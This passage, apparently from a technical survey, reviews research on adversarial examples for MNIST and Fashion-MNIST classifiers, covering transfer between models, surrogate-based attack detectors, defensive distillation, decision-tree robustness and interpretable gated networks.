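The CNN and the nearest-neighbour classifier were the hardest to fool with adversarial examples computed on other kinds of model. The ensemble's vote gave limited protection, probably because several of its members were easy to fool.

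Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Logistic regression was a better source than the CNN for every target except the CNN itself. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) describes a similar asymmetry between 50 small networks and 50 SVMs on MNIST. Compared with random changes, examples computed on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often, but examples computed on the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often. An attacker who wants to fool a CNN should therefore use another network as the substitute.

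The matrix is a poor test of how well attacks computed on the decision tree transfer. Papernot and colleagues could not make the tree attack the same size as the others. It changed the image by 1.05% on average, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the CNN, logistic regression and SVM. Larger changes might have transferred more often.

The tree was the hardest target to imitate but the easiest to fool with transferred attacks. When the researchers trained CNN substitutes on the labels a target assigned, the best one agreed with a CNN target on 89.28% of test digits, but none agreed with the tree on more than 62.75%. The attacks in the matrix came from different source models, which had learned from the true labels. Even so, low agreement on clean digits does not protect a model against transferred attacks.

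### How much weaker is a transferred attack?

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) tested the same undefended MNIST networks against white-box and transferred FGSM attacks. Networks A, B and C are convolutional, and D is fully connected. The paper doesn't give ε for this comparison, but it was probably 0.3, the budget used to train the defended versions. The table converts the published error rates into accuracy.

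| Target | White-box FGSM | FGSM from A | FGSM from B | FGSM from C | FGSM from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35.3% | – | 38.5% | 53.2% | 58.5% |
| B | 15.0% | 54.3% | – | 40.1% | 14.1% |
| C | 18.2% | 59.8% | 44.2% | – | 40.6% |
| D | 7.6% | 38.7% | 25.9% | 34.9% | – |

Average accuracy was 19% under the white-box attack and 42% under the transferred ones. These attackers had the target's own training data, so a less informed attacker would probably do worse.

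In one case the transferred attack did slightly more damage than the white-box one. Examples computed on D left B with 14.1% accuracy, compared with 15.0% for examples computed from B's own gradient. This can happen because FGSM is a weak white-box attack. White-box PGD leaves standard CNNs with less than 1% accuracy at ε = 0.3, so the difference between 42% and 19% understates how much access to the target's parameters helps an attacker.

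An attack that works better on the substitute may transfer less well. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that iterative attacks cause more errors on the substitute than single-step attacks do, but transfer at lower rates. Very small changes also tend to transfer badly, since an image that has only just crossed the substitute's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) surveys the field and cites a large-scale study in which targeted examples, which are designed to produce a chosen wrong label, rarely produced that label on another model.

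All of these measurements come from MNIST. Under white-box attack, standard CNNs fail at smaller perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, so transferred attacks might also need smaller perturbations there. But the same perturbation won't necessarily fool two networks just because both are more fragile, and we can't tell from the MNIST figures how much accuracy a Fashion-MNIST network would keep.

### Why do the same changes fool different models?

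FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so an attack transfers best when the two models' gradients have the same sign at most pixels, though partial agreement can be enough. In the earlier linear example, with 784 weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the attack moved the score by 3.92. If a second linear model has weights of the same size but the same sign at only 60% of the pixels, about 470 pixels move its score in the harmful direction and 314 move it back, for a net change of 0.78. That is a fifth of the white-box effect, but more than five times the 0.14 that random signs typically produce.

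*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* tests whether the gradient signs of the substitutes and the target are related. A chi-square test, which measures how far the agreement departs from chance, gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes and 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and agreement grew as the substitute's training progressed. However, the score doesn't predict how well attacks transfer, since the substitute with the same design as the target had the lowest score but its attacks transferred best.

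One shared adversarial direction would be enough for an attack to transfer, but models can share many. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many by looking for perpendicular directions that each fool the source model. If the loss is close to linear, following the gradient raises it the most for a given ℓ2 budget. At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each produce at least a fraction α of that increase, and there can be no more of them than there are pixels. If a fifth of the full increase is enough to cause an error, an attacker can find 25 such directions.

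They constructed these directions for MNIST images with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and tested each one on a second network. They also tested random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length.

| Measurement | Fully connected networks | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Average number that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
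| Random mixtures that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The fully connected networks shared about 25 directions and the CNNs about two, which fits the CNN's greater resistance in the transfer matrix. However, the budget is large, at more than three times the average ℓ2 distance of 1.36 that Carlini and Wagner needed for a white-box attack on a CNN.

The models' decision boundaries are also close together. For a pair of fully connected networks, Tramèr and colleagues found that, in the adversarial direction, the average ℓ2 distance from a test digit to the source's boundary was 1.64, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. An attacker who goes a little beyond the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second too. The gap was much larger when the source was an SVM, which is consistent with the poor transfer from SVMs to networks. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the cause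 is their SVM's design, which trains a separate classifier to distinguish each digit from all the others.

Some transferable changes can be computed directly from the data, without a substitute model. Tramèr and colleagues computed one average image of all the 3s and another of all the 7s, then shifted each digit towards the other class along the difference between the two averages. The shift had an ℓ2 length of 4 and sometimes left a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still read the original.

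| Model, 3s against 7s | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| CNN | 99.9% | 76% |

A version of the attack for all ten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, reduced the linear model's accuracy to 2% and the CNN's to 66%. Different models evidently rely on some of the same differences between average digits. CNNs rely on them less, so most of a CNN's vulnerability must have another source. One candidate is fragile features that predict the class, like those Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found in colour photographs. Networks of different designs can learn the same features from the same data.

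### When transfer fails

Two accurate but fragile models do not always share adversarial examples, although these explanations might suggest that they do. Tramèr and colleagues found a counterexample using a modified version of MNIST. They first trained a linear and a quadratic model to separate 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of the adversarial examples computed on one fooled the other.

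They then added a signal to two pixels at the centre of each image, allowing pixel values to be negative. The two pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so their product is negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. A quadratic model can compute this product and use it to classify perfectly. A linear model can only add weighted pixels, so it cannot use the signal and still classifies by the shape of the digit.

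Both models remained easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples worked on the other. The quadratic model failed when the attacker altered the signs of the two central pixels, and the linear model failed under ordinary gradient attacks. The attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real one behaves this way. The result shows that attacks don't transfer between two models just because both are fragile; the models must also rely on related patterns.

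### Attacking a model that has no gradients

In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks computed on a substitute model also fool a model that works very differently. A weightless neural network stores patterns in memory instead of learning numerical weights. The version they attacked compares each pixel with a few evenly spaced thresholds and records a 1 or a 0 for each comparison. It splits these bits into groups and, for each digit, counts the groups whose pattern appeared in that digit's training images. It predicts the digit with the highest count. The model classified about 95% of clean MNIST digits correctly.

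The weightless network has no useful gradient, because tiny changes to a pixel have no effect unless they cross a threshold. Coutinho and colleagues trained a substitute with two dense hidden layers of 256 units to reproduce the network's output scores on the MNIST images. They attacked the substitute at ε = 0.15 with four methods, including the basic iterative method (BIM) and a variant with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. The attacks fooled the substitute on 89% to 95% of the digits that the weightless network had classified correctly. The table gives the share of those successful examples that also fooled the weightless network, averaged over three runs.

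| Attack | 1 threshold per pixel | 2 thresholds | 4 thresholds | 6 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.87% | 7.09% | 21.15% | 23.61% |
| BIM | 8.69% | 13.57% | 30.99% | 35.66% |
| BIM with momentum | 7.43% | 15.00% | 25.45% | 39.68% |
| PGD | 4.18% | 8.22% | 17.12% | 30.80% |

Even at the highest transfer rate, 39.68%, accuracy is about 60%. White-box PGD at the same budget reduced the accuracy of Hummel and colleagues' standard CNN to 32.47%.

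BIM transferred better than FGSM in every column, contrary to the earlier evidence that iterative attacks transfer less well. PGD did worse than BIM, possibly because its 40 steps of 0.005 could not cross the whole permitted range after a random start.

Transfer increased with the number of thresholds, partly because more pixels could cross one. In MNIST test images, 81% of pixels are exactly 0. With evenly spaced thresholds and a budget of 0.15, these black pixels can cross the lowest threshold only when there are six thresholds, the lowest being 1/7, or 0.143. Coutinho and colleagues calculate that the attacker can alter the code of 2.9% of all pixels with one threshold, 10.3% with four and 100% with six. The number of changeable pixels can't be the whole explanation, since FGSM's transfer rate rose by less than three points between four and six thresholds.

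Attacking the weightless network directly was far more successful. Coutinho and colleagues used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse image to avoid getting stuck, guided by the network's scores. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the attack fooled the one-threshold version on 60.2% of the correctly classified digits among the first 200 test images, and the six-threshold version on 94.8%.

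The different norms account for part of this gap. An ℓ2 budget of 3 can raise 36 black pixels to the single threshold at 0.5, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 can't raise any black pixel that far. So the one-threshold version may be fairly robust to small changes spread over the whole image, but it is easy to fool with larger changes to a few dozen pixels.

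## Do interpretable surrogates inherit a network's fragility?

Simple models trained to imitate a CNN usually don't repeat its mistakes on attacked images. One such surrogate, a nearest-neighbour classifier, gave the same label as a CNN on about 97% of clean MNIST digits, but on fewer than 2% of the digits altered to fool that CNN. This doesn't make surrogates robust, because they can make different mistakes and an attacker can target them directly.

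### Training a model to imitate a network

To train a surrogate, an experimenter runs the network on a set of images and trains the surrogate on the network's outputs instead of the true labels. The surrogate can learn either the network's predicted label for each image or all ten probabilities, which carry more information. For a badly written 7, the network might give a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, which shows that the two digits look alike.

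To match probabilities, experimenters usually minimise the cross-entropy −Σₖ Fₖ log Sₖ, where Fₖ is the network's probability for class k and Sₖ is the surrogate's. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, split it into two parts:

−Σₖ Fₖ log Sₖ = H(F) + KL(F ‖ S), where KL(F ‖ S) = Σₖ Fₖ log(Fₖ / Sₖ)

The entropy H(F) depends only on the network, so training the surrogate can reduce only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is zero only when the surrogate's probabilities equal the network's.

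Fidelity measures only how often the surrogate and the network predict the same label, so a lower divergence doesn't always mean higher fidelity. For the badly written 7, a surrogate that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label 7 and 0.1 to the label 1 predicts the same label as the network, with a divergence of 0.31. A surrogate that assigns 0.45 and 0.55 has a divergence of only 0.05 but predicts 1.

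Fidelity also depends on the images used to measure it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate model fitted to a chosen set of questions, and notes that explanations can fit equally well but differ on unseen data.

The earlier example with two input values shows why this matters under attack. Suppose the network is the linear classifier whose boundary is tilted by 80° and the surrogate's boundary has no tilt. The second value is always 0 in clean images, so the two models agree on all of them (100% fidelity). An attacker then moves the image (1, 0) by 0.2 directly towards the network's boundary, to about (0.97, −0.20). The network's score falls from 0.17 to −0.03 and its prediction changes, while the surrogate's score falls only from 1 to 0.97.

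### Linear models, soft trees and local surrogates

A linear surrogate, such as logistic regression, is easy to inspect because its 784 weights for a digit form an image showing where ink counts for or against that digit.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a more flexible surrogate. Instead of testing one pixel at each node, as an ordinary tree does, a soft tree applies a learned filter to the whole image and computes the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

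p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), w holds one weight per pixel, b is a bias and β controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf stores ten fixed class probabilities. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, so a leaf reached through branches with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. The tree's prediction comes from the most probable leaf.

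Gradient descent adjusts all the filters and leaves together. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target probabilities and those of each leaf, weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf and summed over the leaves. The printed formula takes a further logarithm of the weighted sum of log probabilities, which must be a mistake because that sum is negative. Training tended to get stuck without a penalty on nodes that sent nearly every image down the same branch.

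On MNIST, a soft tree eight levels deep reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the true labels and the predictions of a CNN with 99.21% accuracy. Frosst and Hinton don't report the second tree's fidelity to the CNN, but the two models' accuracies put it between 95.97% (if they never err on the same image) and 97.55% (if the tree repeats all of the CNN's errors).

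To explain a prediction, a person looks at the filters along the path to the leaf. In a smaller tree, one node separates 3s from 8s with a filter that responds to ink in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8. The filter is a weighted sum of pixels, so faint ink in many of the right places could add up and send the image down the other branch. Frosst and Hinton didn't attack their trees. *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025) reports that soft trees gradually become more robust to attacks as they get deeper, but comparing depths can't show whether imitating a network makes a tree more or less fragile.

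Some surrogates imitate the network only around a single image. The best known is LIME, which Frosst and Hinton describe and credit to Ribeiro and colleagues. It samples variations of the image, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The simple model's inputs indicate which recognisable components, such as patches of the image, are present. A surrogate fitted around an attacked image will tend to reproduce the wrong prediction, because its purpose is to match the network there. Whether surrogates inherit the network's fragility is therefore mainly a question about global surrogates, which imitate the network on all images.

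### Three separate questions

People could mean any of three things when they ask whether a surrogate inherits a network's fragility:

- Does the surrogate misclassify images made to fool the network?
- Does it give those images the same wrong label as the network?
- Does it misclassify images made to fool the surrogate itself?

The answers can differ, as the invented counts below illustrate. Both models classify 100 images correctly before any attack, and the attack on the network then succeeds on all 100.

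| Invented counts, out of 100 images | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the network: surrogate correct | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Attack on the network: same wrong label as the network | 2 | 5 | 85 |
| Attack on the network: different wrong label | 8 | 65 | 5 |
| Attack on the surrogate: surrogate correct | 0 | 40 | 5 |

The attack on the network barely affects surrogate A, but an attacker who targets A directly always succeeds. Surrogate B is usually wrong on the attacked images, but seldom gives the same wrong answer as the network. Only surrogate C repeats the network's errors. Flagging every image on which the network and the surrogate disagree would catch 98 of the attacks with A, 95 with B and 15 with C. A high detection rate therefore rules out a surrogate like C, but can't be used to tell A from B.

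### Surrogates as an alarm

Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, built detectors of this kind, assuming that changes computed for a CNN would affect simpler models differently. They trained logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and naive Bayes as surrogates on the CNN's predictions. The input to each surrogate was either the raw pixels, a summary of the edge directions in each part of the image, or the activations that feed the CNN's last layer.

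Feldsar and colleagues used two CNNs larger than the standard two-layer design, SimpleNet on MNIST and a dual-path network on both datasets. The seven attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and universal perturbations, which add one shared change to many images. With different budgets and universal versions, there were 23 variants in total. At ε = 0.1, PGD fooled SimpleNet on 86% of the MNIST images and the dual-path network on all of the Fashion-MNIST images.

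Feldsar and colleagues tested three alarms:

- The label alarm goes off when the surrogate and the CNN predict different classes.
- The distance alarm adds up the differences between the two models' ten probabilities, and goes off when the total, which can range from 0 to 2, exceeds a threshold.
- The confidence alarm goes off when the surrogate gives its own top class too low a probability.

They set the thresholds to produce about 5% false alarms. They chose the best combination of surrogates using 300 attacked images per attack, then tested it on another 700. The detection rates below include only attacks that fooled the CNN.

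| CNN and dataset | Alarm | Surrogates and their input | False alarms | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, MNIST | Label | Nearest neighbour and logistic regression, pixels | 2.45% | 91.35% |
| SimpleNet, MNIST | Distance | Tree, nearest neighbour and SVM, pixels | 4.75% | 91.99% |
| SimpleNet, MNIST | Confidence | Tree and SVM, activations | 4.89% | 89.12% |
| Dual-path, MNIST | Label | Nearest neighbour, pixels | 3.34% | 98.47% |
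| Dual-path, MNIST | Distance | Tree and SVM, activations | 5.38% | 99.28% |
| Dual-path, MNIST | Confidence | Tree, nearest neighbour and SVM, activations | 4.22% | 99.39% |
| Dual-path, Fashion-MNIST | Label | Nearest neighbour and SVM, pixels | 6.53% | 88.93% |
| Dual-path, Fashion-MNIST | Distance | Naive Bayes and SVM, activations | 5.64% | 97.87% |
| Dual-path, Fashion-MNIST | Confidence | Logistic regression and SVM, activations | 5.49% | 97.77% |

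The label alarm gives the best evidence about inheritance because it directly measures agreement between the surrogates and the CNN. Feldsar and colleagues show the surrogates' accuracy only in a chart, but we can partly infer it from the false-alarm rates. For the dual-path network on MNIST, the alarm used a single surrogate, so a false-alarm rate of 3.34% means that the surrogate agreed with the CNN on 96.66% of clean images (its fidelity). On images that fooled the CNN, the two models agreed only 1.53% of the time.

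The other two label alarms went off only when both of their surrogates disagreed with the CNN. Logistic regression therefore repeated SimpleNet's wrong label on at most 8.65% of the digits that fooled SimpleNet, and the SVM repeated the dual-path network's wrong label on at most 11.07% of the clothing images. These results are evidence against the idea that surrogates simply inherit a network's fragility.

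Feldsar and colleagues don't report how often the surrogates were right on attacked images overall. When an attack failed to fool the dual-path CNN, the nearest-neighbour surrogate agreed with the CNN's correct label 98.06% of the time. The surrogate may also have kept the correct label on most of the images that did fool the CNN, although the failed attacks probably included many of the weaker ones.

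On Fashion-MNIST, the surrogates repeated the CNN's errors more often as the budget grew. The label alarm detected 90% of successful FGSM attacks at ε = 0.1 but only 75% at ε = 0.3, and its rate for PGD fell from 91% to 85%. Its lowest rate was 38%, on a universal version of JSMA that brightened the whole image. For FGSM against SimpleNet on MNIST, the rate instead rose with the budget, from 72% to 94%, but the lower figure comes from only about 60 images because FGSM seldom fooled SimpleNet at ε = 0.1.

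Surrogates that used the CNN's activations imitated it best on clean images. But in the label alarm, most of them scored worse than surrogates that used pixels, on a measure that combines detections and false alarms. Their closer imitation should have caused fewer false alarms, so they must have repeated the CNN's wrong labels more often. A surrogate that shares most of the network's layers therefore seems more likely to repeat its errors.

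The detection rates are somewhat inflated, because the images used to choose the surrogates came from the same attacks as the test images. This probably made little difference on these two datasets, because a single SVM chosen without attacked images did about as well. Feldsar and colleagues also compared their alarms with four existing detectors. MagNet, the best of these on Fashion-MNIST, caught 91.67% of attacks on that dataset, fewer than the distance and confidence alarms. On MNIST with SimpleNet, it caught every attack.

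### An attacker who knows about the alarm

An adaptive attacker tries to both fool the CNN and avoid the alarm. Feldsar and colleagues simulated an attacker with full access to SimpleNet who knew the surrogates' types and settings, but not their learned parameters. This attacker trained copies of the surrogates on EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten characters. The attack used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate images towards the best ones found so far. This method needs no gradients, so it also works on trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

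The results are for 100 MNIST images that the CNN had classified correctly without setting off the alarm:

| | CNN without an alarm | Label alarm | Distance alarm | Confidence alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ℓ2 change | 4.75 | 5.61 | 5.29 | 5.56 |
| Average number of queries | 51 | 425 | 1,181 | 10,000 |
| Attacks detected | – | 74.26% | 16.83% | 89.11% |

The distance alarm failed because its thresholds were high, averaging 0.85. Two models could predict different labels without their probabilities differing enough to trigger it. The label alarm would have caught 80.19% of the same images, so even this attacker rarely got the surrogates to repeat the CNN's error.

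However, a better attack might lower all of these detection rates. Even with no alarm to avoid, the search changed images by an average ℓ2 distance of 4.75, more than three times what Carlini and Wagner needed on another MNIST network. Against the confidence alarm, it averaged 10,000 queries, which suggests that most searches reached a limit instead of succeeding. The attacker also had to rely on copies of the surrogates, and Feldsar and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that ensembles of detectors are weak against an attacker with full access to them. They didn't run the test on Fashion-MNIST because they knew of no suitable dataset for training the copies.

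### Defensive distillation

Some researchers once hoped that training on another network's probabilities would itself be a defence. Papernot and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 under the name defensive distillation:

1. Train a teacher network, dividing its logits by a temperature T before applying softmax.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for the training images.
3. Train a student network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
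4. Classify new images with the student, using T = 1.

In distillation, the student network is as hard to interpret as its teacher, but it is clearly a model trained on a network's outputs. On MNIST, distillation cut the success rate of JSMA from 95.89% to 0.45%. Papernot and colleagues argued that training at a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to small pixel changes, and that this effect persists at T = 1.

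*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the attack had failed for a superficial reason. When training divides the logits by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. In the paper's experiment, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. At T = 1, softmax then gives almost all the probability to one class. A class whose logit is 5 below the highest can still have a probability of up to 0.007, but at 500 below, the probability is at most e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also becomes zero, so the attack can't use it to choose pixels, although adversarial examples still exist. This problem is called gradient masking.

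Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient and simplified the way JSMA chooses pixels. The modified attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against a network trained without distillation, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* applied stronger attacks in all three norms, and they succeeded on every image. For the easiest wrong class, distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance from 1.36 to 1.7 and the average ℓ∞ distance from 0.13 to 0.14. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had no visible effect on the ℓ2 distance. Images computed on a separate, undefended network also fooled the distilled one every time if the undefended network misclassified them with high enough confidence.

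The student was therefore fragile under both direct and transferred attacks. This doesn't prove that it inherited the weakness from its teacher, because a CNN of the same design is about as fragile when trained on ordinary labels.

### Are trees robust, or was the search weak?

Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, reversed the usual arrangement by training neural networks to imitate interpretable models. They tested how easily small, interpretable changes turn a digit into each of the other classes. Because their search follows gradients, which trees lack, they trained neural copies of a decision tree, a random forest (many trees whose predictions are combined) and a logistic regression, minimising the KL divergence from each model's probabilities. They searched for changes on each copy, then checked whether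 the original model also predicted the desired class. For comparison, they searched a CNN directly.

The size of a change is its squared ℓ2 length plus a penalty for every pair of changed pixels. The penalty is smaller when the two pixels are close together. The experiment used 100 MNIST test images, each with nine possible wrong classes, which makes 900 combinations of image and target. The table gives the share of these combinations for which the search succeeded within each budget. These shares are converted from the paper's vulnerability index, which divides by ten classes instead of nine.

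| Model | How they searched | Budget 120 | Budget 350 | Budget 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Directly | 31.1% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Through a neural copy | 11.8% | 22.9% | 30.9% |
| Decision tree | Through a neural copy | 5.0% | 8.1% | 10.9% |
| Random forest | Through a neural copy | 0.7% | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Kuriabov and colleagues conclude that the CNN is clearly less robust than the other models and that the forest is the most robust. However, the comparison favours models that were attacked through a copy, because a change that fools the copy but not the original counts as a failed attack. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the copy is poor, and the paper doesn't report how closely the copies match the originals. Coutinho and colleagues' weightless network, for example, was much easier to fool directly than through a substitute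 model.

The structure of a decision tree lets us check how much the search missed. To send an image to a given leaf, an attacker can take any training image that ends there and copy its values for the pixels tested on the path to that leaf. A path with n tests requires changing at most n pixels. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the squared length of the change is at most n. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds less than 1 to the penalty, so the squared length plus the penalty is at most n².

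A budget of 700 therefore allows 26 changed pixels, which use at most 676 of it. If every digit has at least one leaf within 26 tests of the top of the tree, an attacker can make the tree assign any image to any class, and the true figure is 100% instead of 10.9%. Only a very lopsided tree would fail this condition, since a balanced one needs just 16 levels to give each of the 60,000 training images its own leaf. For a tree ten levels deep with a leaf for every digit, the smallest budget, 120, is enough.

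The decision tree thus almost certainly appears robust because the search for adversarial examples was weak. The calculation doesn't show whether the same is true of the forest, because an attacker would have to change the outputs of many trees at once. Better methods exist for both. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses attacks designed for trees and shows adversarial examples on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, explain that exact optimisation can provide formal guarantees that gradient-based heuristics can't, though it becomes difficult for large models.

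### Copied boundaries, shared data or linearity?

The surrogates that Feldsar and colleagues trained on raw pixels rarely repeated the network's wrong labels, as they often would if imitation copied the network's decision boundary closely. The network's outputs on ordinary images may contain too little information about its boundary in the directions an attacker uses, and a simple model may be unable to reproduce that boundary anyway. Copying works better for attackers who train a CNN as a substitute and query the target on images chosen to explore its boundary. Their success on MNIST is evidence that imitation can transfer fragility, but their substitutes are not interpretable.

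A surrogate and a network trained on the same data can make the same errors even if the surrogate doesn't imitate the network. Tramèr and colleagues shifted digits along the difference between two class averages, and this fooled both linear models and networks. A surrogate trained on the same images as a network would probably rely on some of the same differences. This could explain why the surrogates on Fashion-MNIST agreed with the CNN's errors more often at larger budgets, though Feldsar and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

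The evidence most strongly supports the surrogate's own linearity as the source of its fragility. FGSM fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model almost every time, although that model had learned from true labels rather than a network's outputs. A linear surrogate has the same weakness. Training it to imitate a network may still affect how large a change the attacker needs, since it affects the surrogate's weights.

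To isolate the effect of imitation, an experimenter would have to train the same kind of surrogate twice, once on the network's outputs and once on the true labels, and attack both versions. Frosst and Hinton trained such a pair of soft trees on MNIST but compared only their accuracy on clean images.

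## Are models built to be interpretable more robust?

Interpretable models are usually about as fragile as standard CNNs, unless their training takes attacks into account. On MNIST, a gated network designed for analysis fell from 98.4% accuracy to 0.05% under attack, and attacks fooled ordinary boosted trees with smaller changes than they needed to fool a CNN. Inspecting a model can still help because it may reveal a weakness before anyone runs an attack. The models below learned from true labels, unlike surrogates, which imitate a network.

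### A network with separate gates

Each unit in a ReLU network acts as a gate that is either open or closed. The open gates determine which paths from the pixels to the output are active. In a deep network, it is hard to tell what a gate responds to, because its input depends on all the gates before it.

Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, studied a design that avoids this problem, the deep linearly gated network. It has two parts:

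- The feature network sets the gates. All its layers are linear, and a chain of linear layers is itself linear, so the input to any gate is a weighted sum of the pixels, E·x + p, however deep the gate is.
- The value network computes the class scores. It has its own weights, and it multiplies each unit's output by the matching gate from the feature network.

The gate's value is σ(β(E·x + p)), where σ is the sigmoid function. Rao and colleagues set β high, so the gate is almost fully open on one side of the flat surface E·x + p = 0 and almost fully closed on the other. Displaying the weights E as an image shows which pixels open the gate.

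According to Rao and colleagues, the gates are the only information about the image that reaches the value network, so an attacker has to flip gates to change the prediction. (Their printed formula also multiplies each path by a pixel value, which would give the attacker a second route.)

Small changes to the pixels can flip a gate. Suppose a gate has 784 weights of size 0.05 and E·x + p = 2. If clipping doesn't interfere, a change of ε per pixel can lower the sum by 39.2ε, so the gate flips at ε = 0.051, or about 13 grey levels. The gate is easy to inspect, but it adds up small changes just as a linear classifier does.

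Rao and colleagues trained a fully connected version with four layers of 128 units and a convolutional version with four layers of 128 filters. They attacked both with 40 steps of PGD.

| Gated network, ordinary training | Dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.2 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 97.7% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 88.6% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
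| Convolutional | MNIST | 98.4% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 88.9% | 0% | 0% |

The convolutional version is at least as fragile as the standard CNNs that kept 0.29% and 0.41% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The fully connected version kept slightly more accuracy, but this may be a limitation of the attack. With a high β, a gate's gradient is close to zero except near its boundary, so PGD has less gradient to follow.

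Similarity between classes doesn't explain the failure here either. A fully connected version trained only on trousers and ankle boots classified every clean test image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly. After adversarial training, the same design kept 93.9% accuracy under attack, so perturbations of this size leave enough information to tell the two classes apart.

### What an attack does to the gates

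Rao and colleagues also measured how much different classes use the same gates. For each gate in the convolutional network, they counted how many images of each class opened it, then compared the counts for every pair of classes. A score of 100 means that two classes use the gates identically. The table shows the scores for some pairs in one network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

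| Pair of classes | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 59.7 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 84.0 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| T-shirt and sneaker | 44.4 | 65.3 | 67.4 | 73.5 |
| Pullover and coat | 81.0 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |

In the ordinary network, an attack usually makes the gates of different classes more alike. T-shirts and sneakers share few gates on clean images, but their overlap score rises by 21 points under attack. After adversarial training, it rises by only 6 points. The adversarially trained network has more overlap than the ordinary one on clean images, so its robustness doesn't come from giving each class separate gates.

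Attacks tend to increase the overlap between classes, and the increase tends to be larger in the ordinary network than in the adversarially trained one. Rao and colleagues state that the overlap increases for every pair of classes and that the increase is larger in the ordinary network, but their results include several exceptions, many of them involving the digit 8. For example, the overlap between 3 and 8 falls by nearly six points in the ordinary network, and the overlap between 0 and 8 rises more in the adversarially trained one.

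The overlap scores also can't show which gates cause the errors. If the prediction depends on the gates, some of them must change whenever an attack succeeds. A better test would swap individual gates between clean and attacked images, as Coppola and Lee did with the channels of a CNN.

The distance from an image to a gate's boundary is more informative, because it affects how easily the gate flips. In the fully connected networks, adversarial training moved many boundaries further from the images, and fewer images flipped each gate. Disabling the gates with the largest typical distances sharply reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

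Rao and colleagues also report that, after adversarial training, the gates' weights align less with the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. This seems to conflict with Tanay and Griffin's account, in which fragile boundaries tilt towards directions of low variance. But the alignment measure is a plain product of the components and the weights, so smaller weights would lower it even if their direction stayed the same.

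### Choosing the features by hand

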